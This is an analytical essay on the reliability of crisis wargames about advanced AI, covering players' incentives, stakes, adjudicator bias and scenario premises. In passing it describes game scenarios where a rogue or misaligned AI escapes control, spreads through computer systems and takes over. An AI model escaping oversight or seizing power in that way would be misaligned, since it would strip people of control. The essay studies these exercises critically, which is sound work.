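In Intelligence Rising, a war can at worst end the game by pushing the shared stability score to zero, and players who lose an election keep playing. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) defends games as a way to learn what a crisis feels like, but accepts that people do things in games that they might not do elsewhere because "it's only a game".

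Many players also want to win, and a points table makes winning much clearer than it is in politics. David Banks, who teaches wargaming at King's College London, calls this "gamer mode" in the Lux Capital interview *Why immersion — and not realism — is critical for wargaming*. He found that experts he hired for their knowledge became so keen for their team to win that they often wouldn't judge its moves harshly. He now sometimes pauses the game to remind them that playing authentically matters more than winning. Other players mainly want an interesting afternoon. If Washington and Beijing sign a treaty in the first half-hour and keep it, players have little to do until the debrief, so somebody may cheat on it to see what happens.

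Games also compress time. A turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years in half an hour. Perla and McGrady point out that designers can speed up the story but not the players' thinking. A real president would spend those two years hearing from lawyers, generals, allies and voters, and could change her mind along the way. Most of these people slow a president down, though voters can also push one towards war. RAND's exercise has less of this problem because it plays out only two meetings. But it skips the week between them, when real officials would reconsider the decision and find out which of the first reports were wrong.

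### How a final turn can start a war

Players usually know when a game will end. An invented game with two teams and six turns shows why this matters. In any turn, either team can attack the other's data centres. A team that attacks alone gains three points and its victim loses three. If both attack in the same turn, neither gains any points. Any attack starts a war, and each team then loses two points in every later turn. Each team wants as many points as it can get.

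In turn six, no later turns remain in which a war could take points from the teams. A team gains three points by attacking if the other waits, and avoids losing three if the other attacks, so both attack. In turn five, each team can work out that the other will attack in turn six anyway, so waiting can't preserve the peace. If it attacks while the other waits, it gains three points and loses two in the one turn of war that follows, which leaves it a point ahead. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

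| Turn | Points from attacking while the other team waits | Points if both wait, then both attack next turn |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 (the game ends) |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −5 | −6 |
| 1 | −7 | −8 |

Attacking is better in every row, and its advantage is three points larger if the other team attacks in the same turn. Two teams that reason perfectly back from the last turn, which game theorists call backward induction, would therefore fight from the first turn and lose ten points each, although they would have lost nothing by staying at peace. Few players would reason all the way back to the first turn, but anyone can see that an attack on the last turn carries no penalty, so most attacks should come near the end.

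Real leaders don't have a last turn like this, because a country that has bombed its rival still has to deal with it the following year. A president in her final months in office comes closest, but her party and her country will still face the consequences after she leaves.

Organisers can keep teams from knowing which turn is last by letting a die decide when the game stops. Suppose that from turn six on, the facilitator rolls a die after each turn and ends the game on a one or a two. In turn six, the teams can then expect two more turns on average. A lone attack gains three points and then loses an average of four, for a total of −1, while a lasting peace scores zero. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of another turn is above 60%, provided that each team expects the other to wait. A team that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, but real governments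 also fear being attacked, so any wars that still occur are better evidence of how governments would act.

To detect a last-turn effect, organisers could tell a random half of the groups that the game ends after turn six, and tell the other half that a die will decide when it ends. Every group would play turn six, so the organisers could compare how many attack in it. If 50% attack when they know the turn is the last and 15% attack when it may not be, most of the wars are artifacts of the game. If 50% attack in both cases, the players have some other reason for attacking. The organisers would need to book the room for longer than they expected to use it, because players who know they must leave at five o'clock know roughly when the game will end, whatever the die shows.

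Intelligence Rising needs a version of this test for the attacks that losing teams often launch near the end. A desperate government might really attack, but the game ends when a rival wins, so the loser has no later turns in which to suffer retaliation or find that life under the rival's AI is bearable. A random ending wouldn't solve this, and the facilitator would have to continue the game for several turns after a team wins.

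The last turn of a game can also make the outcome unrealistically peaceful. Two teams can agree to halt AI development in the final ten minutes without having to get the treaty through the Senate or let inspectors into a data centre.

### Does immersion make up for the missing stakes?

Perla and McGrady admit that real people do not die in wargames, but they argue that players in a good game still care about the outcome. Unlike someone reading a novel, who can't affect the plot, a player has to act, explain the decision to the others and watch what follows from it. Perla and McGrady say that players therefore suspend disbelief twice, once when they take on a role and again when they use it to create the story. Players then feel responsible for what happens, which brings some of the stress of a real decision.

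Their evidence for the psychology is thin. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's rise to the presidency took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, as if they had briefly doubted it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". Part of their account of the brain also counts against their argument. They report that people check a story against reality more carefully when they have to act on it. Players have to act, so by that account they should be more aware than readers that the story is invented.

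There is better evidence that stories change what leaders do afterwards than that players act as they would if the stakes were real. Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and it reportedly affected him more than anything he had learned from official sources. The White House ran a wargame on bioterrorism in March 1998, and Clinton later asked Congress for $294 million more for counterterrorism. But a game can change a president's priorities even if its players don't act as they would in a real attack.

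In Dark Winter, a 2001 game about a smallpox attack, former senator Sam Nunn played the president. He later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror", so the players clearly cared. But the designers had assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many, so the danger the players feared was exaggerated.

Banks thinks immersion matters more than realism. He tells his students that a Second World War game with eight pages of rules and one with 65 pages are more like each other than either is like the war. On this view, extra detail adds little. He says wargamers argue that a player absorbed in a role, especially one she knows from experience, will choose much as the real person would. One of his doctoral students is still studying immersion.

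He is surely right about the rulebooks. But players can become absorbed in the contest and forget the role. Banks himself says that competition is part of what draws people in, and it also puts them into gamer mode. In his diplomacy game set in 1914, the teams get flags and a gavel, and people in their fifties bang the gavel "like a maniac". They are certainly immersed, but perhaps in the contest more than in the diplomacy of 1914.

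Playing in the same room may also affect how players act. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* treats physical play as essential to understanding how RAND's players in the 1950s dealt with ethics, and contrasts it with the computer-based games that followed. If Intelligence Rising's records are good enough, its facilitators could check whether players attacked more often online than in person.

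### Officials who held back

The best evidence of how officials behave when nothing is at stake comes from games about nuclear war. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, some against opponents with nuclear weapons and some against opponents without them. Senior officials and officers took part, and afterwards discussed why they had acted as they did. Pauly found that they held back from launching nuclear weapons, though some should have launched out of curiosity if low stakes made everybody reckless.

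Pauly sorted officials' explanations for not using nuclear weapons into five types. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, fear of retaliation appeared in the records of 12 games, the view that nuclear weapons had no practical use in nine, worry about reputation in eight, ethical arguments in only three, and worry about setting a precedent in one. Pauly concludes that officials held back mainly because of the consequences and much less because they thought nuclear weapons were taboo.

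Ludvik admires the study but doubts some of its details. The dataset describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". NATO stayed out when Soviet troops crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so nuclear restraint over Poland might not need much explaining. He also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. These problems mostly affect the explanations for the restraint, but the Polish case also shows that some of the games may not have tempted anyone to use nuclear weapons. The best evidence against that worry is a game called DETEX. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, and the players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attack.

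The officials may have been careful because they did have something to lose. They were playing in front of colleagues and superiors, who might have trusted them less if they had casually started a nuclear war. Perla and McGrady similarly say that players' real relationships affect what they can acceptably do in a game. Pauly also found that the officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. The students had no government careers to protect, but they also knew less about nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. University students who play AI games are in much the same position as those undergraduates.

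According to IDA, an American defence research institute, Soviet planners were convinced that a war in Europe would rapidly go nuclear because that was what regularly happened in NATO's exercises. NATO's staffs may have included nuclear strikes in the exercises simply because they needed to practise the procedures. So an exercise held for training could mislead a foreign government about its rival's intentions.

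### What changes when the money is real

Economists have tested the effect of stakes directly by asking people to make the same choice for real and imaginary money. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) offered people ten choices between two lotteries. The safe one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pick the safe lottery four times and then switch. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90, sometimes paying in cash and sometimes not.

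| Largest prize | Average safe choices, imaginary money | Average safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|
| $3.85 | not tested | 5.2 |
| $77.00 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| $192.50 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| $346.50 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as the real prizes grew, but larger imaginary prizes hardly affected them. Of the 93 people who chose with both real and imaginary money at the $77 level, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less cautious. The results at the two highest levels are less certain because only 19 and 18 people took part. Other economists objected that everyone had faced the small prizes first, which might have exaggerated the effect. So Holt and Laury (2005) ran the experiment again with 216 students, most of whom faced a single set of prizes. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, and from 5.6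 to 5.7 with imaginary money.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended the use of imaginary choices on the assumption that people often know how they would act in real situations. But Holt and Laury concluded that people typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk. People also take more risks with imaginary losses than with real ones. When Laury and Holt used imaginary money, more than half of those who had been cautious about gains gambled to avoid losses. With real money, the most common pattern was caution about both.

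Other results are mixed. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites a review in which 26 of 36 studies found that imaginary stakes changed the typical result, but also several recent studies that found no significant difference. Fitzgerald adds that choices usually vary more when the stakes are imaginary. This could help explain the occasional world wars in the AI Futures exercise, because careless play would produce a few extreme results even if real leaders never went that far.

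None of these experiments settles the argument about immersion, because people filling in a list of lotteries aren't playing a role. Perla and McGrady could fairly reply that a good game would make players care more. But $346.50 was enough to change people's behaviour, and the stakes in a war are far larger.

### Reckless, cooperative or both?

These results give reason to expect players in an AI crisis game to be more aggressive than they would be if the stakes were real. A team falling behind in the race faces a loss, and people facing losses gamble more when the stakes are hypothetical. This is another reason to doubt that a losing government would attack as readily as the losing teams in Intelligence Rising.

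There are also reasons to expect players to cooperate too much. Fitzgerald cites estimates that people overstate what they would pay by 35% to 200% when the question is hypothetical. That research often deals with public goods such as a clean environment. AI safety is also a public good, since everybody benefits from it and each company would rather somebody else paid. If the top of that range applied to games, a player who promised $30 million for safety research would represent a company willing to pay $10 million.

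Players probably overuse options whose real drawbacks fall outside the game, such as the deaths from an attack or the votes a president would lose by making concessions to China. Drawbacks inside the game still restrain them. In Intelligence Rising, researchers who work on safety can't work on winning the race, so investing in safety slows a player who wants to win. In RAND's exercise, players who recommended a back channel to Beijing gave up nothing by doing so. I expect AI games to produce too many wars and too many treaties, because a player with two actions and half an hour feels that she has to do something. Governments in a crisis often wait for better intelligence and announce a review, and I expect players to do this too rarely.

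About 40 of the 105 groups in Green's role-plays reached a different decision from the real parties. An easy first check would be to sort these wrong answers by whether the players were harsher or more conciliatory than the people they represented. The result would apply most directly to pay disputes and company takeovers, but it would show whether players with nothing at stake tend to err in one direction.

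Researchers could also vary the stakes in an AI game, for example by telling a random half of the groups of serving officials that their department heads will read who recommended what. If both attacks and treaties became rarer in those groups, low stakes would be making players more willing to choose either. Paying players for good outcomes would be harder, because the designers would have to decide which outcomes were good. Paying only a few players to save money would also weaken the effect. Anderson, Freeborn and McAlvanah (2019), in *Pay Every Subject or Pay Only Some?*, found that people were less cautious when experimenters paid only some of them than when everybody was paid.

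Fitzgerald's main argument is that such a test must check whether stakes change the effect of what the experiment varies, as well as the average result. Take the experiment that varies whether a briefing blames China or an AI for an attack. Suppose that with nothing at stake, 40% of groups mobilise troops whichever one the briefing blames, while with something at stake, 60% mobilise when it blames China and 20% when it blames an AI. The average is 40% in both conditions, so a researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that stakes don't matter. To find out that blame has an effect of 40 percentage points only when something is at stake, she would have to vary blame and stakes together, using four sets of groups.

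## How do designers, sponsors and adjudicators affect the outcome?

Even if players took a game as seriously as a real crisis, they would control only part of its outcome. The designer chooses what they can do. The sponsor, who commissions the game, chooses its question and often decides what others hear about it. The adjudicator decides which moves succeed.

### The designer chooses what counts

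Designers influence players a great deal by choosing what to score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that recur in Intelligence Rising, and one is that all the players try to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Real AI companies do this too, but the game's rules reward it, so players would do it whether or not real companies did. The rules may also explain why the theft of AI models and research secrets is one of the most common events in the games, since a team that can steal in secret gains a lot by catching up with a rival.

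*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) catalogues the ways professional military wargames fail. It notes that a game's models draw players towards whatever the models handle well. A designer who writes five pages of rules on hacking and one line on treaties will probably see more hacking than diplomacy, and might then report that cooperation is hard.

Players can correct some of what designers leave out. In Intelligence Rising, computing power caused so many disputes that the designers added a way to represent it, at one participant's request. But players have to notice an omission before they can ask for a change, and those with four hours to play mostly accept the game as designed.

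### The sponsor chooses the question

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, describes preparing a game for a senior officer. The officer's staff told Downes-Martin what the officer's top priority was, but he insisted on hearing it from the officer. The officer contradicted his staff, so a game based on their answer would have been useless to him.

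Other sponsors want support for something they have already decided. Weuve and colleagues warn designers that a sponsor may have aims he can't state openly for political reasons. Rubel, in an essay printed with their paper, explains how such a sponsor can keep control. The sponsor has the planning and evaluation done before the event, picks the participants and moderators, and leaves the players to discuss results that are already settled. The report then says that "the game demonstrated" something, although nothing happened in the game. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) write in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that, in the worst case, a sponsor could have the results steered to justify creating or keeping a programme.

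Sponsors can also damage a game by accident. Downes-Martin watched a senior officer and a sponsor's representative force changes on a game halfway through, over the director's objections. Nobody could then compare play before and after the changes, and the sponsor lost information he had commissioned the game to get.

Even if a game is fair, its sponsor can mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Suppose an AI company has a plan for stopping a runaway AI, and a good plan would work in 80% of runs of an exercise, while a bad one would work in 40%. If the company runs the exercise once and publishes whatever happens, a success doubles the odds that the plan is good. If it can run the exercise four times and publish only a success, a good plan will produce at least one success 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴), and a bad plan will do so 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). A published success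 then raises the odds by only about 15%, even if the report is accurate. Readers therefore need to know how many runs took place.

### The adjudicator decides what happens

In the 1820s, Prussian umpires worked out the results of each move with tables and dice. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint on adjudication, reports that by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Wargamers still use both approaches and mixtures of them.

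| Method | Who or what decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed rules and data | The rules can't cover moves that nobody foresaw |
| Semi-rigid | Rules, which the adjudicator may overrule | It may be unclear why the adjudicator stepped in |
| Free | The adjudicator's judgement | The result depends on what the adjudicator believes |
| Panel | Several people, who judge separately | They may all share a mistake |

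The choice of adjudicators matters less in a game about a tank battle, because physics and the records of past battles limit what can happen. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, contrasts this with a game about an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, something that has never happened. Adjudicators of such a game have to decide what could happen, which of those things did happen, and what each team learns about it. He calls these adjudicators the dominant players. They usually have expert advisers, and he asks why the organisers haven't made the advisers the players if they know more than the players do.

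He also thinks that players' decisions in such games are nearly worthless as predictions, because people can't tell what they would do in circumstances they have not faced. The accuracy of Green's role-plays counts against this. But those role-plays had no adjudicator ruling on matters such as whether a bomb hit the dam. In most AI games, each turn begins with the adjudicator's account of what the last turn achieved, so Green's success rate is weak evidence about games that depend on such rulings.

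### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous argument over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge, an exercise that US Joint Forces Command held in July and August 2002. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Most of the fighting was simulated by computer, but real troops also took part at sites in the United States. Blue, the American side, tested new ideas about fast, networked warfare against Red, a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red.

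By Van Riper's account, Blue sent him an ultimatum that ended by demanding surrender. He expected an attack and struck first. Because Blue could listen to his radios, he sent orders by motorcycle and hid signals in the call to prayer. When the fleet came close, he fired a mass of missiles and sent in small boats packed with explosives. He sank 16 or 19 ships, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier. Blue's commander, Burwell Bell, later admitted that Red had sunk his navy.

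The organisers refloated the ships and continued the exercise. Van Riper said they then ordered him to switch on his air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and barred him from shooting down the aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore. He gave up command of Red partway through and wrote a critical report, and the dispute reached the press. He argued that the organisers had scripted the ending, and feared that the military would treat Blue's victory as proof that the new ideas worked.

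General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had told reporters beforehand that Red would be free to win. Afterwards his deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, denied that anyone had rigged the exercise. The organisers' best argument was that paratroopers and Marines were waiting to rehearse real landings, and Kernan said he had to let them do it. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether it was better for a force killed on the first day to sit idle for the next 13 days or to be revived and keep experimenting.

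Pace was right about the ships. Red had already made its point by sinking them, and sending thousands of troops home would have taught nothing more. But the restrictions on Red are much harder to defend if the rest of the exercise was meant to support any conclusions. The command conceded in its own final report that the organisers had restricted Red until the ending was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory, so that victory was no evidence for the new ideas. The command could have avoided most of the trouble by reporting two separate results: Red sank the fleet in a free attack, and Blue landed after a restart under rules that favoured it.

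Red's opening success doesn't prove that a real enemy could have sunk the fleet, either, because it happened once and depended on how the simulation modelled small boats, missiles and ships' defences. People who tell the story as a triumph of cunning over bureaucracy tend to trust the simulation's results only when they favour Van Riper.

AI games will run into the same problem. If the person playing a rogue AI escapes in the first 20 minutes, and a dozen officials have set aside the afternoon to play, the facilitator will be tempted to reverse the escape.

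### The umpire before Midway

Sixty years earlier, Japanese officers had returned a sunken carrier to a game in much the same way. In early May 1942 they met on the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse the attack on Midway and the operations planned to follow it. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, presided. According to a post-war book by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, land-based American planes attacked the Japanese carriers in the game. Okumiya, who was an umpire, rolled dice and announced nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which sank in the real battle a month later. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank, and he later let her take part in the next operation.

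The evidence that a commander ignored a warning from the Midway war game is weaker than writers often suggest. Historians have shown that Fuchida's accounts of the real battle were wrong in important ways, though Okumiya was in a better position than most to know what happened in the game. Ugaki's ruling of three hits was also reasonable on its face, and even that was too many for planes based on Midway. In the real battle, those planes attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without hitting them, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage.

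Reviving the *Kaga* is easier to criticise, since the officers went on to rehearse the next operation as though they could not lose her. But Ugaki had the same reason for reviving her that Pace gave in 2002. The main problem was that Ugaki was ruling on his own headquarters' plan. He may have been correcting a freak roll, protecting the plan, or both, and nobody watching could have known which.

### Who runs the AI games?

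The same three people helped to design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games, recalled the lessons from them and wrote them up with a fourth author. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and admit that the facilitators were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". As a precaution, the fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led the discussion of the lessons, and each facilitator listed his own answers before they compared them. But the three had already been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

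The overlap matters most where a finding depends on rulings. The facilitators report that nationalising an AI company is easier in China, while partnerships between government and companies are easier in the United States. This is plausible, but in the game the facilitator decides whether a nationalisation succeeds. A facilitator who believes that Washington would struggle to nationalise Alphabet will make it hard for American players to do so, and after 20 games that difficulty may look like a finding.

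Time pressure makes this worse, even when nobody means to cheat. A facilitator of Intelligence Rising who has ten minutes to resolve a turn's eight policy actions has 75 seconds for each, barely enough to go beyond a first impression. The same problem arises in the AI Futures exercise and similar games, where at least one player has complained that the results of creative strategies depended on the facilitator's quick decisions.

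Small disagreements between facilitators also add up. Five turns produce 40 policy actions. If two facilitators would rule differently on one action in ten, the chance that they agree on all 40 is about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). The same players making the same moves would almost certainly reach different game states, and their later moves would then differ too.

Groups that worry about AI risk, such as CSER, run many of the published AI games, and facilitators' views about that risk can affect their rulings even when they rule in good faith. When a team rushes out an advanced system in the last turn, a worried facilitator will tend to judge it probably unsafe, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated would give it better odds.

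An AI company that ran its own exercises would know better than any outsider what its systems can do and who can shut them down. But it would also be a party to the crisis that the exercise portrays, and it might want legislators to conclude that its voluntary safeguards work or that slowing down would let China win. Paying for a game can also give a company some influence over it. At least 22 of the Intelligence Rising games were paid workshops, and AI companies were among the groups that arranged games. There is no sign that any client asked for a particular result, but a facilitator who hopes for another booking has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client.

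As with players' beliefs, a finding counts for more if it goes against what the organisers wanted. For example, a company might report that its own staff failed to shut down a runaway AI in an exercise. But readers have to be able to tell what the organisers wanted, which may not be obvious. A company may like being known for building dangerously powerful systems, and a campaigning group may want to show that there is still hope.

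### Rules, dice and rivals

Fixed rules stop an adjudicator from favouring a team or a sponsor, and outsiders can check them, but they can also preserve a mistake for years. Rubel recalls that students at the Naval War College kept complaining about the results a computer model gave their air forces. Staff eventually found that the model used a figure of only 25% for the effectiveness of American tactical aircraft at night, which dated from before night-vision equipment. Staff at the college, writing in War on the Rocks, dispute that more technology in a wargame necessarily makes the analysis more rigorous.

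Epstein tested adjudication methods directly, using 378 moves from nine runs of an exercise about the break-in at Hugging Face. For each move, the player had stated its chance of success and listed points for and against it, and a roll of a 20-sided die had decided whether it succeeded. Epstein kept every move and every roll, and changed only the adjudicator. The original rulebook turned the stated odds into a target number. The other versions used the rulebook's number as adjusted by an AI, a number chosen by an AI, or the median of numbers chosen by four AIs.

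The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes mostly offset each other, the number of successful moves was 271 under the rulebook and 279 under the panel, and anyone who checked only the success rate would have missed nearly all of the reversals. They could matter a great deal, because the story of a game depends on whether the regulator's move or the laboratory's succeeds.

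Epstein also ran some of the AI adjudicators again on the same moves. They changed 3% to 6% of their outcomes when they had to start from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% when they set the number themselves. The rulebook made the rulings more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Players gave their moves an average 58.5% chance of success, and the rulebook raised this to 74.3% because it added points to the roll when a player listed more arguments for a move than against it.

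Epstein's test also has limits, since the players followed a script, the adjudicators were AIs, and he belongs to the Long Game Project, which produced the exercise. He acknowledges that his results measure how much rulings vary, not which ones are right. He is mainly concerned with the grading of AI systems, where researchers often have one AI mark another's open-ended work against a list of criteria. He argues that such a grader usually has about as much freedom as a free adjudicator, and that researchers should publish how often it grades the same work differently. He has not yet tested whether graders behave like the adjudicators in his exercise.

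Rolling dice stops a facilitator from choosing the outcome that makes the best story, but somebody still has to set the odds. If one facilitator gives the US government a 30% chance of nationalising Alphabet and another gives it 70%, their results over many games will reflect those opinions. Dice work better if the facilitator has to announce the odds before rolling, because players can then challenge them.

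Outside adjudicators have less reason to protect the game or its sponsor. But Downes-Martin's point about expertise applies to them too, since nobody has experience of a crisis over superhuman AI. It would help to choose two who disagree, such as a researcher who fears loss of control and one who thinks that fear is overblown, and have each write down the odds of an outcome before hearing the other's estimate. If they write 40% and 50%, the facilitator can average the two and roll dice. If they write 10% and 90%, the question needs research, and the organisers could play out both outcomes.

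Downes-Martin wants analysts to study adjudicators in the same way as players, by asking what they believed and what they meant each ruling to convey. He also recommends giving players' reasons more weight than their moves, because he hypothesizes that beliefs carry over into real life better than decisions do. Elsewhere in the same paper, he warns that people's statements about their beliefs are unreliable, so analysts would have to infer beliefs from what people did.

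Downes-Martin recommends protecting a game from its sponsor by paying for it with money the sponsor does not control, and by recording in the report any change that a senior person forces on the design. Rubel suggested something like an inspector general for wargames, who would watch the big ones and publish a critique. An AI company could invite such a critic into its exercises, but the critic would need the right to publish without the company's approval.

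The best check would be for rival teams to run the same game. CSER and a group that thinks AI risk is exaggerated could agree on a rulebook, recruit similar players and run ten games each. This would be expensive, but Epstein's method suggests a cheaper first step that needs no players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could give the sceptics a written list of moves from old games of Intelligence Rising, without the rulings, and ask them to rule on each one. If the sceptics also let most late attacks succeed and most secret treaty violations go undetected, those findings would not depend on who ran the game. If they ruled the other way on nationalisation, the facilitators should stop presenting that pattern as something the players showed them.

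## How much of the result is already in the scenario?

Even if everyone trusted the adjudicators, the scenario would determine part of the outcome before anyone moved. In RAND's exercise about rogue AI, players in every run wanted to know who had carried out the cyberattack, and Smith and colleagues listed the need to identify attackers quickly first among their findings. But the designers had withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so almost any group would have asked. The players' own contribution was to explain that the answer mattered so much because the right response to one culprit ruled out the right response to another.

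Other findings from the exercise also depend on the scenario. Players thought it might be nearly impossible to stop the AI agents, mainly because the exercise's designers had already spread them through the world's computer systems. Players also wanted experts on the psychology of rogue AI after facing a rogue AI that the designers had made silent. By contrast, only two of the four groups chose to discuss how the public would react. All four faced nearly the same scenario, so this difference probably came from the players. When every group does the same thing, it is harder to tell whether the cause is the scenario, the players' shared beliefs or the problem itself.

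A finding from a game therefore has the form "given these premises, these players did this", where a premise is anything the designers settle before play begins. People who repeat the finding tend to leave out the premises.

### The premises that matter most

Six premises do much of the work in games about AI.

| Premise | How one game sets it | What this makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | In the AI Futures exercise, AI becomes more capable every half-hour | Governments act too late |
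| Starting point | RAND's crisis comes 12 to 18 months from now, with today's vulnerabilities | Officials lack the tools they need |
| Chance that the AI is misaligned (has goals that conflict with what people want) | The AI Futures exercise uses dice | The AI takes over |
| Who leads | An American company leads in the AI Futures exercise, with China close behind | Both sides race and spy |
| Computing power | In one AI Futures game, a single company ran about 20% of the world's AIs at the start and later more than half | A few AIs matter and the rest don't |
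| Winning | Intelligence Rising rewards a three-point lead or a safely built transformative AI | Teams compete |

Under the rules of Intelligence Rising (last row), a treaty that kept all four teams level until the end would not win the game for any of them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The alarm may be justified, but players who race in a game that rewards racing can't validate it. Their racing would be stronger evidence if the rules rewarded staying level equally.

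The chance of misalignment is easier to handle, because dice make the premise visible. Suppose that the AIs take over in 60% of the runs in which the dice make them misaligned, and in 5% of the others. If p is the chance of misalignment, the chance of a takeover is:

P(takeover) = 0.6 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

If the dice make half of the AIs misaligned, 32.5% of all runs end in a takeover. If they make one in ten misaligned, 10.5% do. The overall rate mostly reflects the designers' opinion about AI, but the takeover rates of 60% with misaligned AIs and 5% with aligned ones come from play. If organisers published those two rates, a reader who thought the chance of misalignment was set too high could substitute her own. She can't do this with a premise that is the same in every run, such as the American lead.

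### Why Intelligence Rising runs fast

Intelligence Rising's designers exaggerated the pace of AI progress, partly to keep world politics familiar. A game of five two-year turns that begins in 2024 ends in 2034. If the technology took twice as long, the game would end in 2044, when Xi Jinping would be 91, and the designers would have to invent his successors, several American presidents and the situation in Taiwan. The game would also take two and a half hours longer to play.

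The fast pace limits how much a government can do. At two policy actions a turn, a government has ten in a five-turn game and would have 20 in a ten-turn game. The facilitators found that governments usually react late, but a government with ten actions to cover AI, unemployment, espionage and Taiwan has little choice. The finding therefore depends on the pace, though it is more relevant to the real world because the pace later proved more accurate than the designers' own estimates.

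The designers could measure that dependence by changing one number. A researcher in the game makes a discovery on a roll of five or six, so a team with one researcher on a project waits three turns on average. If only a six counted, the average wait would be six turns. If governments still acted late in the slower game, the pace set by the designers would explain less of the delay.

### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

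Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has described two runs of the AI Futures exercise with different premises and opposite endings. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one, and it wanted to avoid both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

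Kwa attributes this to China having much less leverage. When Washington proposed a pause, it could otherwise have carried on and probably won the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore gained from almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States and would not support it. In the second game, when Beijing wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear the risk. Kwa concludes that China could lead on safety, put everything into catching up on computing power, and still be in trouble.

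This is a good hypothesis, but the two games can't confirm it. There was no game in which neither government was cautious, so we can't tell whether China's caution achieved anything, or whether the result of the first game depended on America's. Chance also played a part. The AI player in the second game drew the AI's goals at random and got an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. If the draw had produced a harmless AI, the humans might have kept control without a treaty.

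The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. If a round covers three months, China had three rounds to win allies and negotiate a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons, signed in 1972. A late start suits the AI Futures Project's purpose, because the project thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before AI can do a research engineer's job. But that is a forecast about governments, and starting the game so late leaves China without the years that diplomacy normally takes.

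Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, thought China could have played more boldly by pressing harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try again. Organisers could test this by giving China to a more aggressive team and keeping everything else the same. If that team got its pause, the first team's timidity had decided the game. If several bold teams also failed, the late start or the shortage of computing power would be a better explanation.

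Two runs can still show that something is possible. Players found that a careful China can fail because it has nothing to offer an American government that leads the race and won't compromise. Diplomats could assess that without a game. The easy victory in the first game is useful to somebody planning a pause, but it is little evidence of how likely a pause is. Anyone who gives the kind of American government assumed in that game one chance in ten should give this route to safety at most one chance in ten, however easily the players won.

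### Are the games circular?

A critic could say the games are pointless because the designers assume a race, fast progress and an AI that may be dangerous, and then report that racing towards dangerous AI ends badly.

The criticism that a scenario already contains its result is fair when a finding only repeats a premise, as when players race because the rules reward racing. But people don't automatically know everything that follows from their assumptions. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer.

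Kwa's second game included a consequence of this kind. Missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most new AI chips, then mattered more, because each month's production was a larger share of the remaining stock. In an invented example, the stock equals 40 months of Taiwanese production, so one month adds 2.5% to it. After strikes destroy three-quarters of the stock, one month adds 10%. Kwa then noticed that the same thing could happen without a war, if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip and made the old stock nearly worthless. Neither point depends on how well the players imitated governments, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

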